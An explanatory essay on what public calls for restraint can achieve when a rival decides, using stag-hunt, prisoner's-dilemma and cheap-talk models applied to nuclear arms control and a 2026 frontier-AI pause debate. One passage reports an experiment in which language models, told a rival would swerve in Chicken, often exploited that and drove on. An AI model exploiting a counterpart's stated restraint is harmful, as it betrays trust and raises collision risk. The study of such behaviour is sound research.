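# What Public Statements Can Achieve When the Decision Lies with a Rival

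## What a statement can change when a rival decides

States and companies that compete over a dangerous technology sometimes publicly call for restraint. A government proposes a halt to weapons tests, or a company says that its whole industry should slow down. Often the party making the statement (the speaker) cannot bring about the result, because the outcome depends mostly on what another state or firm (the rival) does. To restrain is to hold back from the weapon or technology, and to race is to press ahead with it. Much of the thinking about such statements comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

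When a rival makes the decision, it is not obvious why the speaker should say anything. The AI industry faced this problem in 2026. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American AI developers increasingly agreed that progress might soon have to slow, but were convinced that no company could risk slowing alone. Companies and policymakers also feared that a slowdown in one country would hand the lead to China. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepted that a pause by one company would mostly pass the lead to whoever kept going. Yet companies, their employees, academics and campaigners kept making statements. Unless these were pointless, a statement can do something useful without settling the matter.

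### Who speaks, and what they say

Some statements call on others to act without committing the speaker to anything. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), American state lawmakers called on frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, to agree on pacing their work. In the Pacing the Frontier petition, more than 1,200 AI workers likewise asked Washington to help build the means for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

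A conditional pledge is a promise to restrain if named others verifiably do the same. Many statements come close to this without making the promise. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's June 2026 statement that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The statement sets out what a pause would require but does not promise that Anthropic would stop if those requirements were met. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went less far at Davos in January 2026. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records that when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause, he answered "I think so", which expressed support for a hypothetical pause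 without committing to any step.

In a unilateral commitment, the speaker promises restraint without waiting for a matching promise, as the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did in 1985 when he announced a halt to nuclear tests. A warning makes a claim about the world without promising anything about anyone's conduct. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates published "We Must Act Now", which the law firm CMS (2026) summarises as a warning of an economic change that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. One document can contain more than one kind of statement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems may come to build their own successors, and it also sets out the conditions for a pause.

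It matters who is speaking, because speakers differ in what they can deliver. A government can stop its own weapons tests, and a company can stop its own training runs. Employees can refuse to work or resign, but they do not set policy. Scientists and campaigners usually have nothing to hold back, so they warn and call on others to act. Early in the nuclear age, for example, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago had no arsenal to offer in exchange for international controls. According to Citizens for Global Solutions, a group that favours world government, a statement drafted for them by Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, treated such controls as immediately urgent. It argued that world government would not arrive before the arms race became acutely dangerous.

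Speakers also differ in what they stand to gain. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before its June statement. A rival who suspects a commercial motive has a reason to discount the warning, though the timing does not show that it was insincere.

### Two games and one table

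Suppose two sides each choose once, at the same time, whether to restrain or to race. The numbers below are the payoffs to the side choosing the row, and the other side faces the same table.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Joint restraint is the best result for both sides. But a side that restrains while the other races gets nothing, and a side that races gets at least 2 whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if everyone keeps to his post, and each may be tempted away by a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) describes the choice as a pull between mutual benefit and personal risk. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, because each side does best to match what it expects the other to do.

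A side's best choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that it thinks the other will restrain. Restraining brings 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 4*p* on average. Racing brings 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

The same figure follows from comparing the two possible mistakes. A side that trusts its rival and restrains gets 0 instead of 2 if the rival races. A side that distrusts its rival and races gets 3 instead of 4 if the rival restrains. The loss from misplaced trust is twice the loss from misplaced distrust, so a side restrains only if it thinks its rival is more than twice as likely to restrain as to race, and it races if it thinks the two equally likely.

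The 2/3 threshold is specific to the payoffs in this table, and restraint requires more confidence when the fallback is better. In Skyrms's version, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, and the threshold is 3/4. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a version in which the safe choice is worth almost as much as joint success, so a hunter would need to be more than 7/8 sure that the other will hunt stag.

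If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the rest of the table stays the same, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a side that is certain of the other's restraint does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, though both would prefer the 4 they would get from joint restraint. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, compares the two games in the same way, turning one into the other by changing only the reward for exploiting a partner who cooperates.

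A speaker can influence a rival's decision by changing the rival's belief about what the speaker will do. Suppose the game is the stag hunt in the table and the rival puts the chance that the speaker will restrain at 0.6. Restraint is then worth 2.4 to the rival and racing 2.6, so the rival races. If a statement raises that belief to 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so the rival restrains. A statement that raises the belief from 0.3 to 0.4 shifts it by the same amount, but the rival still races because racing is worth 2.4 and restraint only 1.6. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither shift would change the rival's decision.

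Warnings can also influence a rival by changing its estimate of the payoffs. A rival might decide that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous than it had thought, and lower its payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1. In the stag hunt, the threshold then falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so a rival with a belief of 0.6 restrains even though it has learned nothing new about the speaker's intentions. A warning might also persuade the rival that winning the race is worth less than it had thought. If the payoff for racing alone drops from 5 to 3, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, but if it drops only to 4.5, racing remains the better choice at every belief.

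A description of a rivalry seldom makes clear which game the two sides are playing. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds test scenarios for AI models by matching entries in a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. It associates races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Of the 1,612 entries, 604 involved real strategic interaction between several parties, and each of those fitted about three of the six games on average. A language model did the matching and was told to include every plausible game, so the average partly reflects that instruction. Still, the same rivalry can look like a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt until someone specifies what each side would gain by winning alone.

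Skyrms also shows, in both works, that repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. Suppose that, in the version where a side racing alone gets 5, each round has a 60 percent chance of being followed by another, so the sides expect two and a half rounds in all. Each side either races throughout, or restrains until the other races and then races in every later round. Two restrainers expect 10 each, and two racers expect 5 each. A racer who meets a restrainer gets 5 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 8, while the restrainer expects 3. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, and it is the better choice if the chance of meeting a restrainer is above 1/2.

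Repeated rounds can make restraint worthwhile only if each side can see what the other did in the last round and further rounds are reasonably likely. With these payoffs, racing is again the better choice against either kind of opponent if the chance of another round falls below one third. A side that believes the winner of the current round will win for good has no reason to consider later rounds.

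### What a statement is worth

The threshold governs the rival's choice. The speaker has a separate question, which is whether to speak at all, and for that a simple sum is enough:

value of a statement = (change in the chance of rival restraint × what that restraint is worth) + gains in later rounds − costs to the speaker − harm through the rival's reaction

A statement can make a rival less likely to show restraint. It can also do harm without changing that likelihood, for example if a rival that was going to race anyway now races faster. The speaker can lose business, face political criticism and be put at a disadvantage by any restraint it has promised.

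How much a speaker gains from the rival's restraint depends on what the speaker does. In the stag hunt table, a speaker that restrains gains 4 (4 instead of 0) and a speaker that races gains 1 (3 instead of 2). Even a speaker that secretly intends to race therefore wants the rival to hold back. The rival knows this, which is one reason to distrust what the speaker says.

A statement usually changes the chance of rival restraint only slightly, partly because it changes the rival's choice only if it moves the rival's belief across the threshold. Suppose a speaker does not know how much the rival trusts it and treats every belief from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A statement that raises the rival's belief by 0.1 changes the rival's choice only if the belief started between about 0.57 and 0.67, which has a one in ten chance. If the speaker also thinks there is only a one in five chance that the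 game is a stag hunt, and that it is otherwise a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the statement would have no effect, the statement raises the chance of restraint by 2 percentage points.

Whether a 2-percentage-point rise in the chance of restraint justifies a statement depends on the stakes. Suppose the rival's restraint is worth 1,000 units to a government, so the statement brings an expected gain of 20. If criticism at home does 5 units of harm and irritating the rival does 3, the net gain is 12, and the government should speak. Now suppose the same restraint is worth 100 units to a company. The expected gain is 2, the harm is again 8, and the company loses 6 by speaking. The government gains from speaking if the statement raises the chance of restraint by more than 0.8 points, while the company needs a rise of more than 8. But the company would come out 1 unit ahead if the statement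 also made a future agreement more likely and that was worth 7 units to it.

The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is easy to abuse. A speaker that thinks humanity's survival is at stake can justify almost any statement by multiplying a tiny probability of helping by an enormous value. But the same multiplication applies to a tiny chance of making things worse, so the speaker still has to give some reason to think the statement makes a good outcome more likely.

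### Cheap talk, costly signals, focal points and common knowledge

Cheap talk is a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked. The economists Farrell and Rabin argue that many of their colleagues confuse "cheap" with "useless". People respond to talk, and their responses affect the payoffs. They give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and a firm that does not. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she were able and hate it if she were less able, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can ask her. If the demanding job is better paid and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm will learn nothing from what she says.

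In that second case Sally may need a costly signal, meaning a statement or act that a sender with other intentions (or, in her case, less ability) would find too burdensome to imitate. The chapter *Cheap Talk* in Skyrms's book *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* mentions a Harvard degree in classics, which may have no bearing on a job but can still be reliable evidence of intelligence and enterprise. A public statement can be cheap talk or a costly signal. A state that meant to go on testing could easily make a speech in favour of restraint, but it would be reluctant to close a test site in front of inspectors.

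A focal point is an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to expect it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go if they had agreed to meet someone in New York but had not chosen a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. A public proposal can create a focal point. Two states that would both accept a limit on missiles still have to settle on the same number, and a number that one of them has named in public is an obvious candidate.

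A public statement can make information common knowledge, while a private letter carrying the same information does not. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose a mediator privately tells each of two companies that the other is willing to pause. Each now knows that the other is willing, but doesn't know that the other has received the same message. Each may therefore suspect that the other still expects a race and will race for that reason. If the two companies announce their willingness from the same stage, they remove that doubt.

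Some experimental evidence suggests that cheap talk changes what people do. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, human subjects played three simple games with no information about their opponents, with cheap talk, or after seeing what their opponents had done in the previous round. Talk and observation both increased cooperation and improved coordination compared with no information, though neither worked perfectly, and which worked better depended on the game. Cobben and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI models. Non-binding messages improved results across the games overall but worsened them in Chicken, where each side wants to press on if the other gives way and a collision is the worst outcome. When told that the other side would swerve, models often drove straight on, and collisions rose from 6 to 26 percent. Governments may behave differently from students in a laboratory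 or language models, but the result in Chicken suggests that a believable promise of restraint can lead a rival to take advantage of it.

### Five views

Disagreement about public statements is largely disagreement about which terms in the sum are large, and whether they are positive.

- Words change nothing, because a rival that gains by racing whatever the speaker does will race whatever the speaker says.
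- Words coordinate: where both sides would rather restrain together, a public statement can give each enough confidence in the other to do it.
- Words inform only when they carry a cost or a condition, since a speaker that meant to race would make any free and unconditional promise just as readily.
- Words prepare later agreements, by putting a proposal into circulation and winning it supporters before the rival is ready to accept it.
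- Words backfire when the rival takes them as a sign of weakness or as a trick, and races harder.

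## The view that words cannot move a rival

A sceptic about public statements can argue from the prisoner's dilemma, where the rival does better by racing whether or not it believes a promise of restraint. The speaker faces the same payoffs, so it has no reason to keep the promise.

Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusion about two colleagues who each choose how much effort to put into a joint project. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player in each pair first sent a written note about what he or she would do. In 71 of 90 pairings the sender promised to cooperate, and in 59 of those 71 both players then defected. Farrell and Rabin, however, mention studies with moderate stakes in which people cooperated if they expected the other player to, as though the game were a stag hunt. States and companies may not be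 inclined to do the same.

### Talk that nobody has to believe

The sceptic has a further argument that covers games in which both sides would like to cooperate. Suppose the rival ignores whatever the speaker says. The speaker may then as well say the same thing whatever it knows or intends. But if its words don't depend on what it knows or intends, the rival is right to ignore them. Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so this is an equilibrium. Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

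This proves little by itself. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction when the speaker has no reason to lie. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. If two friends want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the other goes there. The sceptic therefore has to show that the rival has a good reason not to believe the speaker, and that depends on how much the two sides' interests differ.

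Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information a sender can convey to a receiver when their interests only partly overlap. In their model, the sender knows a number that the receiver does not, and the receiver chooses an action that affects them both. For example, the number might be the danger of a technology on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver might be a rival developing it. The rival wants its level of restraint to match the danger. The sender wants the rival's restraint to be 0.1 higher, perhaps because an accident would hurt the sender more.

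The speaker cannot credibly report the exact figure. If the rival believed the report, the speaker would add 0.1 to it. If the rival subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the speaker would add 0.2, and so on without end.

A vaguer report can work, though. Suppose the speaker says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The rival responds to "low" with restraint of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the middle of each range. A speaker that knows the danger is 0.2 wants restraint of 0.3. It tells the truth because the resulting 0.15 is much closer to what it wants than the 0.65 it would get by lying. The dividing line falls at 0.3 because a speaker at that point wants 0.4, midway between the two responses.

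Even vague talk loses credibility as interests diverge. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky 2024) gives a formula for this version of the model. It implies that a speaker can credibly distinguish up to three levels of danger if the gap between the two sides' wishes is 0.05, and up to two if it is 0.1. At 0.25 or more, the speaker's statements convey no information.

Wolitzky also describes two situations in which talk can carry no information. In one, whatever one side gains the other loses. In the other, the receiver chooses between two actions and the sender always wants the same one. The second situation is a serious problem for calls for restraint. A company that wants its competitor to pause whether the danger is great or small has a reason to call it great either way, so its warning is not evidence of danger.

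### A promise that any speaker would make

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that promises run into the same difficulty even in the stag hunt, where both sides like joint restraint best. A speaker that means to race still gains from the rival's restraint (by 1 in the stag hunt table, compared with by 4 for a speaker that restrains), so both kinds of speaker would promise to restrain.

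Suppose the rival thinks that 60 out of 100 speakers like this one mean to restrain and 40 mean to race. If all 100 promise to restrain, the rival still puts the chance of restraint at 60 percent, which is below the two-thirds it needs, so it races. The promise would help if some racers kept quiet. If half of them did, 60 of the 80 speakers who made the promise would mean it, and at 75 percent the rival would restrain. But the racers have no reason to keep quiet. Aumann concluded, in a passage that Charness quotes, that an agreement of this kind "conveys no information about what the players will do".

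Farrell and Rabin use two tests to show why a message fails. A message is self-committing if the speaker would have a reason to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. The friend who names a restaurant passes both tests. She will go there if she expects her friend to come, and she would not want to send her friend there if she were going somewhere else. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint fails both tests. In the stag hunt, the promise is self-committing, because a speaker that expects the rival to restrain gets 4 by restraining and only 3 by racing. But it is not self-signalling, because a speaker that means to race also wants the rival to believe the promise.

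John Harsanyi, another game theorist, had used both mutual benefit and risk to predict which equilibrium players will choose, but Aumann's argument persuaded him to rely on risk alone. By that standard, both sides in the stag hunt table would choose to race. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of the argument but still suspect that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. The laboratory experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* support Aumann, but most of Charness's go against him.

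Part of the disagreement is about timing. Charness cites an earlier paper in which Farrell called Aumann's criticism compelling if a player decides what to do before deciding what to say, but thought the matter unclear if the player speaks first. Aumann's criticism applies well to a government that has already paid for a new missile when it calls for restraint. A government that is still undecided might promise restraint, expect the rival to believe it, and then find that restraint has become its own best choice.

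Aumann's argument also depends on an arming state gaining from its rival's restraint. In Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. Arms races are seldom like this, because a state that is building missiles would usually prefer that its rival not build them.

### Gray's paradox

Some students of arms control reach a similar conclusion from history. In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray described the paradox that the more inclined states are to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons significantly. Sibylle Bauer, who thinks arms control is still useful, sums up the position as "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Keith Payne recalls a favourite quip of Gray's, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?", in the foreword to Dodge's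 *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026).

If Gray is right, the statements that come before an agreement do little to bring it about. Relations improve for other reasons, and leaders then make hopeful speeches and sign treaties. The same speeches would not have produced a treaty while relations were bad.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) applies this to Russia and China. He argues that both want to overturn the world order that the United States wants to keep stable, and that their military build-ups serve that aim. Appeals to stability as a shared interest would therefore fail. Dodge argues that even real restraint has had no effect. After the Cold War the United States stopped nuclear testing, cut its forces and put off modernising them, and in Dodge's account no adversary reciprocated. If that is right, speeches about restraint are unlikely to influence a rival either.

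But Dodge also writes that the Soviet Union took advantage of American restraint on missile defence to expand its arsenal. That would mean the Soviet Union responded to the restraint, though in the wrong direction, rather than ignoring it.

Perkovich, in *No Losers*, replies to the paradox that pursuing restraint can improve relations, which in turn helps restraint. His example is President Lyndon Johnson's letter to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in January 1967. Johnson warned that if both sides built up their forces, each would bear colossal costs without becoming much safer. According to Perkovich, the letter started the process that led to the first treaties limiting strategic weapons and missile defences, signed in 1972, well before the Cold War ended. Dodge answers that Moscow greatly increased the number and lethality of its strategic warheads after signing. The letter was also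 secret, so it is better evidence that hostile governments can usefully talk than that public statements work.

Gray's paradox is hard to test, because a critic can call any treaty between enemies unimportant and any treaty between friends unnecessary. A statement can help most when two rivals are in a stag hunt and trust each other almost enough to cooperate. Gray in effect claims that this is rare, because rivals are usually either so hostile that racing is always better or trusting enough to restrain themselves without prompting. Perkovich thinks cases in between are more common than Gray does.

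### The case against an AI pause

Critics made a similar case after Anthropic said in June 2026 that a coordinated and verifiable slowdown would probably be good. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore calls a pause "structurally unlikely". He argues that AI is now so central to US-China competition that complying with a joint pause would be "strategically irrational for either party". He also thinks the comparison with nuclear treaties counts against the proposal, because those treaties controlled deployed weapons rather than physics research and relied on inspections that took decades to set up. States, he adds, are now less willing to accept the burdens of serious verification.

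Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists obstacles that Anthropic had acknowledged. Training an AI model is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that carries on while others pause could take the lead. Goldstein adds that nobody could enforce a pause without physically monitoring the supply of AI chips. He also points out that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China, whose participation a global pause would require.

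Secrecy raises the payoff for racing alone, because a hidden racer may gain a lead that others cannot close. It also prevents the others from responding in later rounds, because they don't know that anyone has cheated. Both effects make the contest more like a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Goldstein's view of China resembles Aumann's argument. Goldstein thinks China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage. China would have reason to express that interest whether it meant to race or wanted restraint, so the expression is weak evidence either way.

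Hahn also objects that Anthropic did not say what would end a pause. The company agreed that any credible pause needs a defined trigger, a defined end and someone to judge both, but specified none of them. A rival can hardly judge what joint restraint is worth without knowing whether it would last six months or ten years.

These objections are strong against a pause that nobody can verify, but weaker against a call to build the means of verification, because verification would change the situation the critics describe. Goldstein still thinks Anthropic was right to issue the warning and that a collective effort is worth trying despite steep odds, and Hahn thinks the call deserves serious attention.

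### What the sceptic has to assume

The simplest version of the sceptic's case holds only if a side does better by racing alone than under joint restraint, and Aumann's version holds only if a racer gains when its rival holds back. The sceptic also assumes that the rival cannot check what the speaker says. If a government publishes test data that its rival can reproduce, the publication is not cheap talk, and these results do not apply to it.

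The number of options also matters. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good the customer buys, so it can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a government that always wants its rival to restrain could credibly say which of two limits would suit the rival better, provided it was indifferent between them. Wolitzky questions how robust this is, since even a slight preference for one option could determine what the seller says.

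Repeating the game helps talk less than one might expect. With a 60 percent chance of another round, a speaker facing a restrainer expects 10 from restraining and 8 from racing, so a promise of restraint is self-committing. But a speaker who plans to race also wants the rival to believe the promise, because racing brings an expected 8 against a restrainer and 5 against another racer. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two competing firms. A firm that proposes that both firms cut output would like the other to agree even if the proposer plans to cheat. The proposal becomes self-signalling only if the punishment for cheating leaves the cheater worse off than if neither firm had ever cooperated. With the numbers above, each later round would have to be worth less than 0 to the racer. Yet Farrell and Rabin note that antitrust law discourages such talk between competitors, and they think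 experiments and common sense mostly support the law.

Finally, the sceptic's games include only the speaker and the rival, but a public statement also reaches voters, employees, investors and other governments. If those people would punish a speaker for breaking its word, some speakers that meant to race would not promise to hold back, so the rival could learn something about a speaker's intentions from hearing that promise. These listeners can also act themselves. A company's call for a slowdown may fail to persuade its competitor but still persuade a legislature that can regulate them both.

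## The view that talk can coordinate rivals who both prefer restraint

Rivals that both want restraint can still fail to agree on what form it should take. If one state stops at 850 missiles and the other at 1,150, the first may conclude that the second is cheating and start building again, even though both would have accepted any equal limit between 800 and 1,200.

Some of Schelling's focal points stand out without anyone proposing them. Among missile limits between 800 and 1,200, 1,000 stands out because it is a round number. A ban on all nuclear tests stands out from a ban on tests above a certain size, because the size limit could be set at many levels. A public statement can also turn an otherwise unremarkable limit, such as 940 missiles, into a focal point.

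A private message coordinates rivals less well than a public statement. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, retells the problem of two generals who will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may be captured. The first general sends a plan but will not attack without a reply. The second replies but will not attack without knowing that the reply arrived. However many confirmations get through, whoever sent the last one cannot be sure it arrived, so the plan never becomes common knowledge.

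It can help if only one side makes the proposal. If one state prefers a limit of 900 and the other 1,100, and both announce their preferences on the same day, they have two candidates to choose between. Charness makes this point about a game in which two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which. A message from one player should settle the choice, but simultaneous messages can conflict. Ellingsen and Östling (2009) reach a similar conclusion in theory in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, finding that among inexperienced players, two-way talk improves on one-way talk in some games and does harm in others.

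According to Khan, Schelling's reasoning implies that two sides in a stag hunt might not need to talk. If both know that a conversation would end in joint restraint, they can restrain themselves without having it. Khan does not find this wholly convincing. One problem is that a side can use a focal point to work out where to meet its rival, but not whether the rival wants to come.

### How a few committed racers can frighten everyone

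Schelling also described how two people who want peace can reason themselves into a fight. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think the burglar thinks so. Either may therefore fire first.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turned this reasoning into a model of an arms race. Two governments choose at the same time whether to restrain or race. Each knows its own cost of arming, *c*, but not its rival's. The cost covers more than money. It is higher for a leader who would rather spend on reducing poverty, and lower for one who enjoys the prestige of a new weapon. Take a case in which racing alone brings a gain of 0.05, being caught unarmed brings a loss of 1.1, and every cost between 0 and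 1 is equally likely. The payoffs to the side choosing the row are then:

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −1.1 |
| Race | 0.05 − *c* | −*c* |

A government with a cost above 0.05 likes joint restraint best and would race only out of fear. The 5 percent of governments with lower costs are committed racers, which race whatever they expect the rival to do. In about 90 percent of pairings, neither government is a committed racer.

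If a government thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, racing is worth 0.05(1 − *p*) − *c* on average and restraint is worth −1.1*p*, so it races if its cost *c* is below 0.05 + 1.05*p*. Every government must assume at least a 5 percent chance that its rival is a committed racer, and at *p* = 0.05 the threshold is 0.1025. Governments with costs up to 0.1025 therefore race as well, which raises *p* to 0.1025 and the threshold to about 0.158. The next two steps raise the threshold to 0.216 and 0.276.

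If every government with a cost below *c* races, the threshold for racing rises to 0.05 + 1.05*c*, which is always higher than *c*. After fourteen steps the threshold passes 1, and every government races, including those with the highest costs. The political scientist Robert Jervis had argued that arms spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them, but in this model leaders race even though they understand the spiral perfectly.

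The same thing happens whenever the distribution of costs meets what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For every cost *c*, the share of governments with costs up to *c*, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, must be at least *c*. The example meets this condition because 1.1*c* is always at least *c*. Under the condition, any share of committed racers above zero is enough. If only one government in a thousand is a committed racer, the reasoning takes nearly fifty steps but reaches the same result. Few governments are likely to reason that far, so the result is better read as a tendency than a forecast.

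The spread can stop if some governments would never arm because arming costs them more than being caught unarmed, a possibility Baliga and Sjöström (2011) allow for in *The Hobbesian Trap*. If costs in the example range up to 1.2 instead of 1, one government in twelve would never arm, and their formula implies that only a third of governments race. The spread also stops if everyone knows one side's cost. With the original numbers, a government publicly known to have a cost above 0.1025 can safely restrain, and its rival can then restrain too unless it is a committed racer. A peaceful government therefore has good reason to reveal its reluctance to arm, but any government can claim to be reluctant.

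### Messages that stop the spread

Suppose that before choosing, each government announces either "Hawk" or "Dove", as cheap talk. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious arrangement, in which governments with low costs say Hawk and the rest say Dove, fails and that a race follows for certain. As in Aumann's objection, an aggressive government would rather say Dove, because saying Hawk gives its rival a reason to arm in self-defence.

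In their solution, the most and least aggressive governments say the same thing, while those in between say something else. Solving their equations for the example gives three groups. The very tough governments, which include all the committed racers, have costs below about 0.27 and say Dove. The fairly tough have costs from 0.27 to 0.38 and say Hawk. The normal governments have costs above 0.38 and also say Dove.

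If both sides say Hawk, both restrain. A committed racer would not have said Hawk, so each knows that the other is willing to restrain. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both race. If both say Dove, the normal governments restrain and the very tough ones race.

The table shows why none of the groups gains by lying. It gives the average payoff of three governments under each plan. If a government says "Hawk", it restrains when its rival also says "Hawk" and races otherwise.

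| Cost of arming | Say Dove, restrain if the rival says Dove | Say Dove, then race | Say Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (very tough) | −0.31 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| 0.32 (fairly tough) | −0.33 | −0.29 | −0.28 |
| 0.80 (normal) | −0.39 | −0.77 | −0.71 |

The very tough government does best by posing as a dove and arming against rivals that believe it. The normal government hates arming, and saying Hawk would draw it into far more arms races. The fairly tough government dislikes the risk of trusting a dove that may be lying, but it would also rather not pay for weapons it does not need. By saying Hawk, it learns exactly what its rival will do and can match it. The whole arrangement depends on the small advantage this government gains from honesty.

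When a government hears Dove, it learns that its rival is not fairly tough. That leaves a 30 percent chance that the rival is very tough, which is enough to make any government with a cost below about 0.37 race. But all the governments with costs between 0.27 and 0.38 have already said Hawk, so fear doesn't change the decision of any government that said Dove, and the spread stops.

Aumann was therefore right about the committed racers, who do promise restraint. The promise still carries some information because the fairly tough governments do not make it.

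Baliga and Sjöström prove that this kind of talk can bring the chance of joint restraint as close to certainty as one likes, provided committed racers are rare enough. In the example they have to be very rare indeed:

| Committed racers | Both restrain | One races, the other restrains | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | 58% | 30% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 15% | 3% |
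| 1 in 4,000 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

Without talk, both sides always race in all four rows. Talk makes every kind of government better off on average, but when one government in twenty is a committed racer, it leaves a trusting government exposed to an armed rival in a third of all encounters. If the loss from being caught unarmed is 2 instead of 1.1, no equilibrium of this form exists once committed racers make up more than about 4 percent of governments.

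Even when such an equilibrium exists, the two sides may not find it. In the example, another solution to the same equations has almost half of all governments saying Hawk. It produces joint restraint 45 percent of the time when one government in twenty is a committed racer, and that share rises only to about half as committed racers become rarer. Babbling is also an equilibrium, and in it everyone races.

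Baliga and Sjöström find each kind of speaker in history. Winston Churchill was a sincere dove when he proposed in 1913 that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday", but Germany responded as a hawk and the naval arms race continued. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded arms control agreements with it. These cases show that the categories make sense, but they do not test the model, because almost any combination of messages and outcomes would fit one of the categories.

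The model applies to doubt about what a rival wants. Reassuring words do not help if the danger is false alarms from a warning system. They also do not help if racing alone brings a large gain, because the game is then likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. An outsider who wants a conflict can also send messages, which can set off the same spread of fear.

### When a free threat is believable

Talk can also carry information between adversaries with much less in common. In 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, replied privately and delicately that Germany could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany gave up nothing by replying and made no commitment, yet from then on Russia expected it to support Austria-Hungary.

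Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that Germany's reply was evidence that it cared about Austria-Hungary because of how Russia might have responded. A country that feels threatened can build weapons, find new allies or strike first, as well as give way or stand firm. Germany was afraid that Russia would turn to France, and Russia knew it. If Germany had cared little about Austria-Hungary, it would not have taken that risk.

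In Trager's numerical example, a speaker wants to deter a rival from taking some step, and the rival initially sees a 14 percent chance that the speaker would fight over it. If the speaker makes a threat, there is a 34 percent chance that the rival will prepare for war and then start one. The speakers least willing to fight therefore stay quiet, and only 46 percent make the threat. The threat raises the rival's estimate to 31 percent. The rival then backs down 66 percent of the time, but never does so if the speaker says nothing. Talk can also reduce the chance of war, from 14 to 4 percent when the rival is slightly less likely to be willing to fight than in this example.

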